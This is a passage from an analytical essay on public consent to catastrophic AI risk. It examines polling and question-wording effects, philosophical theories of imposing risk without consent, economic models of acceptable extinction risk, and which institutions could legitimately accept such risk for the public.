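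This helps explain a difference between Quinnipiac's results and those of campaign groups. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, only 30% chose something similar to a pause. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has a reason to prefer questions that produce support for a pause, but its figure can still be accurate for the question it asked.

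Smaller details can also shift answers. YouGov noted in 2023 that one of its polls asked about AI becoming more intelligent than humans before asking whether AI might end humanity, while another did not. People who have just considered the first question may give a more worried answer to the second. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people estimated the chance of extinction on a slider that started at 0%, which may have lowered their estimates.

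Question wording affects experts' answers too. The survey of AI authors asked a random subset of them about extinction caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, because the general question includes every case the narrower one covers. The narrower wording probably made one route to disaster easier to imagine.

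Who answers can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about the dangers of AI gave a median estimate of existential risk from AI of around 50% before the event. AI researchers had said 5% in response to the question from which this one was adapted. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

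A low response rate can have a similar effect, because people who care about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. About 15% of the AI researchers contacted took part. Suppose that 40% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of those who didn't answer would have. The true share would be 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 20% = 23%. If both groups held the same views, the low response rate would not distort the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey made researchers look more alarmed than they are.

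### Whether the China argument changes people's minds

Supporters of racing can reply that people favour caution only because pollsters have not reminded them of China. The best test would be to tell a random half of respondents that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States, then ask everyone the same question. Some recent polls approximate this by including the argument in the question.

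Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 American voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development of AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports the results of a September 2026 Politico poll in *Most Americans Believe the Risk That AI Will Destroy Humanity Is Real* (2026, in Chinese).

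| What people chose between | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, or not (Quinnipiac) | 86% | 9% |
| Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News) | About 80% | About 20% |
| Pausing work on more advanced AI, or continuing because of its benefits (Politico) | 48% | 31% |
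| Letting the United States fall behind for the sake of safer AI, or taking risks to lead (Politico) | 43% | 37% |

Merely mentioning China did not produce a majority for speed. But voters in the Fox News poll could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. In Politico's last question, choosing safety meant giving up the lead, and respondents split almost evenly. The cautious side led by 17 points on that poll's question about a pause and by 6 points on its question about falling behind.

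The fear of losing to a rival therefore probably weakens support for caution, though the questions differ in too many other ways to tell by how much. Even when falling behind was the stated consequence, slightly more people chose safety. A question that named China and described what a Chinese lead might mean could reverse that result, as could one that described what losing control of AI might mean.

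About 8 in 10 US adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could call both goals important, so the poll does not show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

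### Citizens' panels

A poll usually records people's first reactions. A citizens' panel brings people together to learn about a subject, question experts and debate before they reach a conclusion. Organisers often select the members by lottery and adjust for age, sex and other traits, so that the group resembles the population.

In 2023, 11 members of the British public formed a People's Panel on AI around the time of the government's safety summit at Bletchley Park. They attended public events on AI, talked to experts, and recommended a global body, including citizens, to govern AI, though the government had not promised to follow their advice.

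AI companies have consulted far more people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one of these projects, describes several of them in an essay (Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*):

| Project | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model | Anthropic trained a test model on the principles, and it was less biased in some areas |
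| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public opinion | Nothing close to the scale that OpenAI could support, in Landemore's view |
| Meta's first Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Two more forums |
| Meta's later forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users | No permanent forum |

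These projects show that companies can consult people in many countries, and that the results can improve a product. But the companies chose the topics and decided what to do with the answers. They didn't ask participants in any of these projects how large a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, or how fast the company should develop AI. A small team inside Anthropic, with help from a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for its models that the company published in January 2026.

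Landemore proposes a much larger process, in which AI models would first interview huge numbers of people around the world and produce draft principles within months. Groups would then revise the draft online, and citizens' assemblies in many countries would feed into a global assembly that could approve or replace it. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because AI users are not representative of humanity and the models that summarise their answers are not value-neutral. In its defence, she points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them.

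That reply works for principles that people can revise. It is weaker for a decision to accept a risk of extinction, since nobody could correct it afterwards. Her proposal would also depend on companies and governments choosing to follow the result, because no court could enforce it.

### A majority in a poll is not consent

Even if 60% of people in a perfect survey said they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits, a developer could not claim that the public had consented. Unlike a patient who signs a consent form, a survey respondent may spend only a few seconds on a question about the end of humanity. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents were not sure whether AI was moving too fast.

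The other 40% would also have refused, and their neighbours' willingness to take a risk does not make them willing. A majority may sometimes have the authority to decide for everyone, as "Who could accept AI risks for the public" discusses, but that authority comes from fair political institutions, not from a survey.

Most of the people at risk have not been part of any sample, either. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population but supply most of the answers to questions about AI and extinction. Opinions elsewhere can be very different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questions people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, so the answers are weak evidence of how much catastrophic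 risk Chinese people would accept.

Finally, poll results bind nobody. Respondents can change their minds the next day, and companies can ignore the results. Most Australians in the Queensland survey would wait ten years for safer AI, but the survey doesn't oblige any developer to wait. Voting worked in the experiments by Hauser and colleagues because it bound every player.

Using AI is not consent to its risks, because a person who gives up chatbots still faces the same chance of catastrophe. SmarterArticles reports that in YouGov's October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but this does not show that they accept the risks.

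People have not clearly handed the decision to developers either. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

Polls can still show that a claim of public support is false, which takes much weaker evidence than proving consent. Only 2% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, and only 8% told AP-NORC the same. These results would count heavily against an official's claim that Americans want AI to move faster, because an error of a few points could not turn either figure into a majority. Polling also counts against campaigners' claims that most Americans want to halt AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred to slow it down and only 30% preferred to stop until someone could evaluate its safety.

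## Arguments about when a risk may be imposed without consent

No developer could get consent from eight billion people, and a survey cannot supply it. Drivers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because every car trip slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and no driver asks pedestrians first. If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive, or even throw a frisbee in a crowded park. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if consent were never required, a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping friend, and the friend would have no complaint as long as the gun didn't fire. Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson made this puzzle prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, and philosophers have since looked for a rule that allows driving but not Russian roulette on a sleeping friend.

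*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes a real dispute over risk imposed without consent. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google's company Waymo was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." None of the protesters had been hurt, so their complaint was about the risk itself.

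### One town and two chemical plants

Suppose that a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town of 10,000 people. In Case A, the plant would leak a little poison, giving each resident an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. In Case B, it would leak nothing but would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding and killing the whole town. Each resident's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. The possible outcomes are very different:

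| Outcome | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 36.8% | 99.99% |
| Exactly one person dies | 36.8% | 0% |
| Several people die, but not everyone | 26.4% | 0% |
| Everyone dies | Practically 0% | 0.01% |

If the two cases involved eight billion people instead of 10,000, Case A would almost certainly kill about 800,000 of them. Case B would almost certainly kill nobody but would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. Road accidents resemble Case A, and losing control of a superintelligent AI resembles Case B.

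### Expected benefit

The simplest answer to the puzzle is that people may impose a risk when its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. On this view, the company should build the plant if it would probably kill one resident but make a medicine that saves two. The view explains why people may drive sober but not drunk, since drunk driving adds a lot of danger for almost no benefit. It also gives regulators a calculation to use when they can't ask everyone for consent.

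The main difficulty is that the benefits may go to people who are not in danger. Suppose the plant makes shampoo slightly cheaper for customers in other towns. With enough customers, the savings would add up to more than the value of the residents' lives, and the company could build the plant even though the residents got nothing.

Anyone who counts only expected deaths must treat Case A and Case B as equally bad. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones points out that in his model of AI, a 10% chance of human extinction is equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people would reject this equivalence, which could make them less willing to accept a risk of extinction.

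A defender of expected benefit can reply that each additional death should count for more than the last. Kent argues that the harm to society from many deaths is at least proportional to their number, and may be greater. He also warns that a shared risk can look trivial to each person. Most people ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of dying, which he compares to an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark. But when he wrote, a 1 in 50 million chance of everyone on Earth dying amounted to about 120 expected deaths.

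However, giving extra weight to large disasters conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose that a factory must either send one of two workers to certain death or give each an independent 50% chance of dying. The second option is fairer and has the same expected number of deaths, but it carries a 25% chance that both workers die. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict is general when people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich worked out when it extends to people whose risks are linked, as they are in Case B.

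It is unclear whether most people give extra weight to large disasters. In an early survey, *Equity and Public Risk*, most respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to independent risks that might kill several. But a later review from ICSI, a French institute for industrial safety, found more evidence against such a preference than for it. Extinction also differs from even a very large accident because it prevents anyone from living afterwards, as "Accepting risks for people not yet born" discusses.

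### A right not to be exposed

On another view, each person has a right not to be endangered, and small benefits to others cannot override it. The sleeping friend therefore has a complaint even if the gun doesn't fire. The philosopher John Oberdiek, whose argument Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves that person fewer safe places to walk even if they never step on a trap.

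This view leads to paralysis unless its defenders limit the right. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to do so. One is to set a threshold, so that only a large enough risk violates the right. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes such a probability limit as the most obvious solution. But small risks add up. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, a hundred plants could each impose a risk of 1 in 20,000 without violating anyone's rights, and together expose the town to a risk of about 1 in 200. In a race among many AI developers, a separate threshold for each release would have the same flaw.

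The other way is to let people infringe the right as long as they compensate those they endanger. A driver would then owe damages to anyone she injures, but if every infringement creates a debt, she also owes something to everyone she passes safely. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that the people who impose risks have rights too. A ban on driving would protect pedestrians by restricting other people's freedom to travel, so appealing to rights doesn't by itself settle whose should prevail.

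Each resident faces the same danger in Case A and Case B, so a simple right against being endangered cannot distinguish the two cases. A duty to compensate can, because in Case A the company can pay the family of a resident who dies, while in Case B most of the families would die too. In a worldwide version of Case B, nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

### Contractualism

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare one person's objection with another's instead of adding everyone's gains together. Saving a million customers a penny each on shampoo therefore cannot outweigh one person's objection to a serious risk of death. On Rahul Kumar's version, a drunk driver who hits nobody still wrongs pedestrians, because they were entitled to expect him to keep the danger within reasonable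 limits.

Contractualists disagree about when to judge people's objections. Ex ante contractualists, such as James Lenman and Johann Frick, judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose the plant's medicine would cut each resident's chance of dying from disease by 1 in 1,000. Every resident would then be safer with the plant, so nobody could reasonably reject the plant, even though it might kill someone. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp uses this idea to argue that regulators should permit a socially useful but risky activity only if they expect it to leave nobody worse off.

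However, the verdict can depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. Suppose the company knows that its poison will kill one resident but does not know which. Each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the victim, so the benefits may be good enough for all of them. If a blood test then shows that the victim will be a woman named Maria, she faces certain death and can reject the plant, even though the number of deaths has not changed. The company therefore had a reason not to offer the test.

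Ex post contractualists look instead at the harms that people actually suffer, a view that Scanlon first held but later abandoned. They can take Maria's death seriously whether or not anyone knew beforehand who would die. But almost any common activity eventually kills someone, so this view also tends towards paralysis. The philosopher Endörfer suggests compensation as a compromise, because banning every useful activity that might kill someone would mean giving up a great deal.

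Ex ante contractualists cannot tell Case A from Case B, because each resident has the same prospects in both. Ex post contractualists can, but they may conclude that Case B is better if they weight the strongest objection by the chance that anyone will have it. The chance that at least one person will die is 63% in Case A and 0.01% in Case B. Because they do not add objections together, they cannot count the extra 9,999 deaths against Case B. They could change the theory so that the number of deaths matters, but this would bring back the aggregation that contractualism was meant to avoid.

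Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the problem is general. In her view, many contractualist principles add up harms and benefits under another name, and the rest work only in unusual cases and would forbid all action if applied to ordinary life.

### Fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson argues that one person may expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most drivers are also pedestrians at other times, and even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. On this view, people may drive without a separate agreement for every trip, but the interests of those they endanger still count.

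Deciding what to measure the advantage against is harder. The residents may be better off with the plant than without one, yet worse off than with a slightly more expensive plant that has a stronger tank. Similarly, an AI developer might truthfully tell people that they will be better off with its AI than with no AI, even though they would be better off still if it spent another year on safety.

Hansson's test does not immediately distinguish Case A from Case B, because each resident's expected advantage is the same. But an exchange of risks usually continues over time. In Case A, the residents can notice the first deaths and demand changes, or ask other towns to take a turn at hosting the plant. In Case B, an explosion might kill them before they have any evidence that they made a bad bargain.

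### Freedom from domination

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people is sometimes wrong because it puts them at someone else's mercy. They draw on republican political theory, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else holds unchecked power over her. An enslaved man with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, since the master could change his mind at any time.

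On this account, power is dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it cannot control it. In the self-driving car case, companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid California's stricter rules, and the residents had no say in the decision. Their lack of say explains the mother's complaint better than the size of the risk does, because she objected that nobody had asked her. It also explains why a cheque might not satisfy her, since the company would still control how safe her street was if the tests continued.

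Critics can object that a frisbee player also endangers other people at will. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is one reason against imposing a risk, and that benefits can outweigh it in everyday cases. That is sensible, but someone still has to weigh the benefits against the harms. They also acknowledge that their account fits young children poorly. When a Chinese researcher edited the genes of two babies in 2018, he exposed them to a risk of cancer, but the wrong he did them was not mainly a loss of independence. *Freedom and Domination* (2024) describes a further objection, that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not merely on whether it is possible.

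Under the theory, Case A differs from Case B if the company has more impunity in one than in the other. After a death in Case A, the survivors can sue the company or close the plant. An explosion in Case B would kill all the residents, leaving only outsiders to punish the company, and in a worldwide version there would be no outsiders. In both cases, the residents could reduce their dependence if they had the power to inspect the plant and shut it down before anyone died.

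### Whether a well-informed person would accept the risk

If a well-informed person would accept some danger from AI in return for its benefits, the lack of actual consent might seem less serious. Economists have tried to estimate how much danger such a person would accept.

In Jones's model, the answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number γ. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of income is worth about as much as the one before. When γ is 2 or more, later doublings are worth much less. Jones assumes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. These are the largest one-time risks of extinction that would be worth taking:

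| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite income has a small effect because of how the model values money. When γ is 2, an average American's life today is worth 6 on the model's scale, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. An increase from 6 to 7 justifies a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%. Incomes would also grow without AI, which cuts the limit to 7.1%.

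The value of longer life has no such ceiling. Jones gives each later year 1% less weight than the one before. On that basis, cutting the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of an average life from 50 of today's years to about 67, and that gain alone justifies a 25% risk. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on income growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about income, finding that when γ is above 1, a planner acting for society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

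The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts even more weight on medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping their death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

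The 97% figure is only the break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either killed them or doubled their remaining years, even though it would leave their average lifespan unchanged.

People of different ages would also give different answers. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 5 years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk of death below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would do so only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom infers that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A developer therefore cannot assume that everyone would accept a gamble just because one well-informed person would.

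In the surgery comparison, the patient could also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's models that include safety research, the best choice is often a delay of a few years at most, or a short pause once the technology is ready. But the harm of a short delay is exaggerated in these models. They use a death rate of 1 in 40 people a year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to less than 1 in 100 people a year.

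Even at the lower rate, a long delay could lead to many deaths. The ten-year delay that most Australians in the Queensland survey supported would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, but about 8% of people would have died of ordinary causes during that time. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would have caused more deaths than it prevented.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, readers objected that people care about their children and the future of the world as well as their own remaining years. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

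Hypothetical consent to an unavoidable risk also does not extend to a risk that somebody could easily have reduced. A patient who would accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery has not accepted it from a surgeon who could reduce it to 1% by waiting a week for better equipment. Similarly, a person might accept some risk from AI for the sake of longer life but object to the extra risk that developers create by racing. To rely on hypothetical consent, a developer would have to show that people would accept its actual plan when a slower and safer one was available.

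### Applying the theories to AI

Nobody can move away from an AI that has escaped human control, whereas a resident of Chandler could move away from the test cars at some expense. Maheshwari and Nyholm measure dependence by how hard it is to leave. By their measure, people exposed to AI risks are about as dependent on developers as anyone could be. Staying on Earth also cannot count as tacit consent. Some researchers insist on actual consent, and Rost cites the argument that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

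A catastrophe could also be permanent. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk more damage than people could realistically repair. Extinction exceeds that limit. But if AI is delayed, the deaths of people it might have cured are permanent too, so irreversibility also counts against delay.

Most of these theories are hard to apply when the probabilities are disputed. In a simpler version of Jones's model with γ equal to 1, a society that faces a 1% risk of extinction for each year it uses advanced AI should use it for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. If the risk is 2% a year, it should never start. Experts disagree by far more than a factor of two. Defenders of a rights threshold and ex ante contractualists would both need to decide whose estimate counts. If the developer makes that choice, it gains another form of unchecked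 power. Averaging the estimates would not remove the conflict with fairness. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, in its model, sharing risks more equally conflicts with reducing uncertainty about the total harm.

The benefits of AI may be unequal even though everyone shares the danger. Suppose a release makes its developer's shareholders rich but does nothing for a subsistence farmer in Malawi. A supporter of expected benefit could still approve it if the shareholders gained enough, but the farmer could reject it under ex ante contractualism or Hansson's test. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) proposes giving everyone a share of the benefits in return for the risk they bear. A large enough share could answer the farmer's objection that the bargain is unfair. But if she couldn't enforce the promise, she would still depend on the developer's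 goodwill.

The theories also differ on a common excuse for racing, which is that a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway. If this is true and only one of the systems would be released, someone who counts expected benefits has little reason to object. A defender of rights can reply that a gunman does not acquire a right to shoot because another gunman is waiting. A contractualist can reject any principle that lets every competitor use the same excuse, since no competitor would then have to stop. On the domination account, the public is no freer under one unaccountable developer than under another.

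Under all five theories, it is wrong for a developer to skip a cheap and useful safety test merely to beat a rival by a week, if being first brings the public no benefit. The theories differ when a developer has taken every affordable precaution, the remaining chance of extinction is 1%, and success would bring large medical benefits to everyone. Someone who counts expected benefits to people now alive could approve, and so could an ex ante contractualist, because even the most cautious people in Jones's model would accept a 1% risk. Hansson's test might also permit it, provided no safer way to get the same benefits existed. Someone who believes in a right against all but tiny risks would refuse. On the domination account, the developer would still need to be accountable to the people it endangers, and "Who could accept AI risks for the public" examines which institutions could hold it accountable.

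## Who could accept AI risks for the public

People can agree that new medicines are worth a 1% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about who may accept that risk. A developer cannot ask everyone, so if the risk is to be accepted at all, someone would have to accept it on behalf of others.

### Four tests

A person or institution has a good claim to accept a risk for others if it passes four tests:

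- Authorisation: the people exposed to the risk gave it the power to decide, directly or through a fair political process.
- Accountability: it answers to all of those people, who can remove or penalise it if it decides badly.
- Information: it knows enough about the danger, the benefits and the alternatives.
- Refusal: if it says no, the risk does not go ahead.

A parent who agrees to a child's operation does so without the child's authorisation only because the child is too young to give it. That reason does not apply to adults who are merely hard to reach. The refusal test matters because accepting a risk is a decision only if refusing it is also possible. An official who cannot stop a dangerous model is therefore not accepting its risks for anyone.

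Accountability for a catastrophe has to come beforehand, since there may be nobody left to demand it afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades AI governance on several scales, borrows three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must get information about a decision, a forum must be able to debate it, and that forum must be able to pass judgement with consequences. On a separate legitimacy scale, the paper gives its lowest grade to private bodies that exercise something like government power without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected.

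No candidate passes all four tests:

| Candidate | Authorised by those exposed? | Answers to all of them? | Has the information? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads and boards | No | No | More than anyone else | Only for their own models |
| Employees | No | No | Much of it | Only for their own company, and only together |
| Users | No | No | Very little | No |
| Expert bodies | No | No | As much as companies share | Not without powers from a government |
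| An elected national government | By its own citizens | Only to its own citizens | If it can make companies disclose it | Within its borders |
| A treaty body | Indirectly, through governments | Partly | If inspectors get access | If its members enforce its decisions |
| A world referendum | By those who can vote freely | Voters bear the risk themselves | Unevenly | If governments carry out the result |

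### Company heads, boards and employees

*‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) recounts an interview in which Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2026) reported that he has also said power over AI became concentrated "almost by accident".

His frankness doesn't give him a mandate. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, makes a similar point about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. A company can think hard about its principles and publish them, but Abiri argues that only democratic institutions can supply the authority to impose them on everybody. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that companies that copy the procedures of public institutions may treat people more fairly but still haven't been chosen by any political community.

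OpenAI's leaders see competition as part of the answer because they think it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. However, a customer who switches from one chatbot to another is still exposed to the dangers of both.

Competition also makes it harder to refuse AI risks on the public's behalf. When Altman called in November for limits on superintelligence, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it, in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The sarcasm is fair about OpenAI's own models, but Altman can't hold back anyone else's, so he can't refuse the whole risk for the public.

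An agreement among developers would make refusal easier. A statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) calls for them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify, on the grounds that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. The framework is not intended to replace government action. Companies hardly need a mandate to hold back their own models, but if they agreed that models below some limit were safe enough, they would be accepting the remaining risk for everyone without authorisation.

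Employees know things that outsiders don't, and a developer could not train a model if most of its researchers refused. One person alone has much less influence, as Rotblat found at Los Alamos. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The public cannot choose or dismiss a company's employees, many of whom benefit when the company grows.

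The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) turned to the US government rather than claim the right to decide for everyone. One signer, John Schulman, also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Whether using a chatbot is consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left.

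People's conduct is good evidence of consent only if they know what they are agreeing to, can decline without unreasonable hardship, and escape the risk by declining. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to think she is agreeing to a chance of human extinction. If she stopped using chatbots, her employer might object, and she would still face the same danger.

A user can accept some of an AI product's ordinary risks, such as a bad recipe. If the developer added a clause to its terms of service in which users also accepted the risk of catastrophe, even a user who read and understood the clause could agree only for herself, not for a neighbour who has never used AI.

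Users may still share responsibility for the race because their payments help fund it. But paying for something dangerous doesn't give a person authority over everyone it endangers, just as a customer who buys shampoo from the chemical plant can't consent to its risks on behalf of the town.

### Experts and democratic control

In the summer of 2026, the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings (2026), the meeting drew on the first report of a new international scientific panel. Such a panel can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but deciding whether that chance is acceptable also requires a judgement about values.

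In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers who study human extinction have mixed up these two tasks. Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

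Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind this definition the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that becoming posthuman could be valuable, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can matter more than effects on people alive today. They think few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopular beliefs can be true, but experts who hold these beliefs might recommend a gamble that most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

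Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study how catastrophes could happen separately from what would make the future good or bad. Citizens' assemblies would then examine their policy recommendations, which would also need approval from a wider public. Cremer and Kemp give three reasons:

- Humanity's future is a shared project, so excluding people from it requires a strong justification.
- Groups of people who think differently can make better decisions than groups of individually more accurate people who think alike.
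- Voters act as a safety catch, because they are unlikely to tolerate a gamble that could kill them.

The claim about better decisions rests partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Everyone in that model agrees on which of two solutions is better, but people who argue about AI often disagree about what a good outcome would be. To support the claim about a safety catch, Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and that the public has little support for using nuclear weapons. But a famine kills a government's own voters, so preventing famines is weaker evidence about how democracies handle dangers to foreigners. An elected American government, for example, tested hydrogen bombs in the Marshall Islands.

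Democracies can also give away control in a crisis. Cremer and Kemp note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They fear that governments could similarly use the threat of extinction to justify secrecy and mass surveillance.

### Karpf's case for governments

An elected government passes the authorisation test for its own citizens, who can vote it out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that governments should decide how fast AI develops because the industry cannot restrain itself. He believes that Amodei is sincerely worried, but not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic.

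Karpf is especially critical of Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. He says that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He argues that such monitoring does not work without a government's power to impose heavy fines.

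In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf suggests that companies would slow themselves down if governments strictly enforced liability for the websites their models hack. This could also reduce larger dangers, since a company that can stop its agents from breaking into websites has better control of them generally. But the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from risking extinction, so a government would also need the power to stop a dangerous model in advance. Amodei agrees, and The New Republic quotes his proposal that governments should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models they consider too risky.

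Karpf also thinks Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Amodei's later proposals, from November, are some evidence against this, since he does not want compliance with an AI law to protect companies from lawsuits.

Governments are often slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

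How far lawmakers lag behind AI also depends on how fast companies choose to develop it. A company that finds lawmakers too slow can wait for them, and Amodei himself argues that pacing development would leave more time for public deliberation.

Even a government that moves quickly controls only its own territory. The Hoover Institution distinguishes between regulating how people use AI and regulating the development of more capable models. One country can regulate use, but it cannot by itself limit what developers elsewhere build. This applies less to the United States than to most countries, because so many leading developers are American.

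### Accepting risks for foreigners

About 96% of the people whom an American decision could expose to catastrophe are not American, and they depend on a government they cannot vote for. One of them, a foreign national who works at Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, called a US-supported effort to pace AI "existential".

Governments routinely endanger foreigners. They let ships carry oil past other countries' coasts and let power stations release smoke that drifts across borders. A country that needed every foreigner's permission could do very little. But these risks are usually small, and neighbouring countries impose similar ones on each other.

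An emergency could justify a larger risk. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and only one government has a rocket that can deflect it. If the rocket has a 1% chance of failing and dropping debris on another country, the government may have to launch it without asking that country. The government did not create the threat, and waiting would be worse for everyone, including the people under the flight path.

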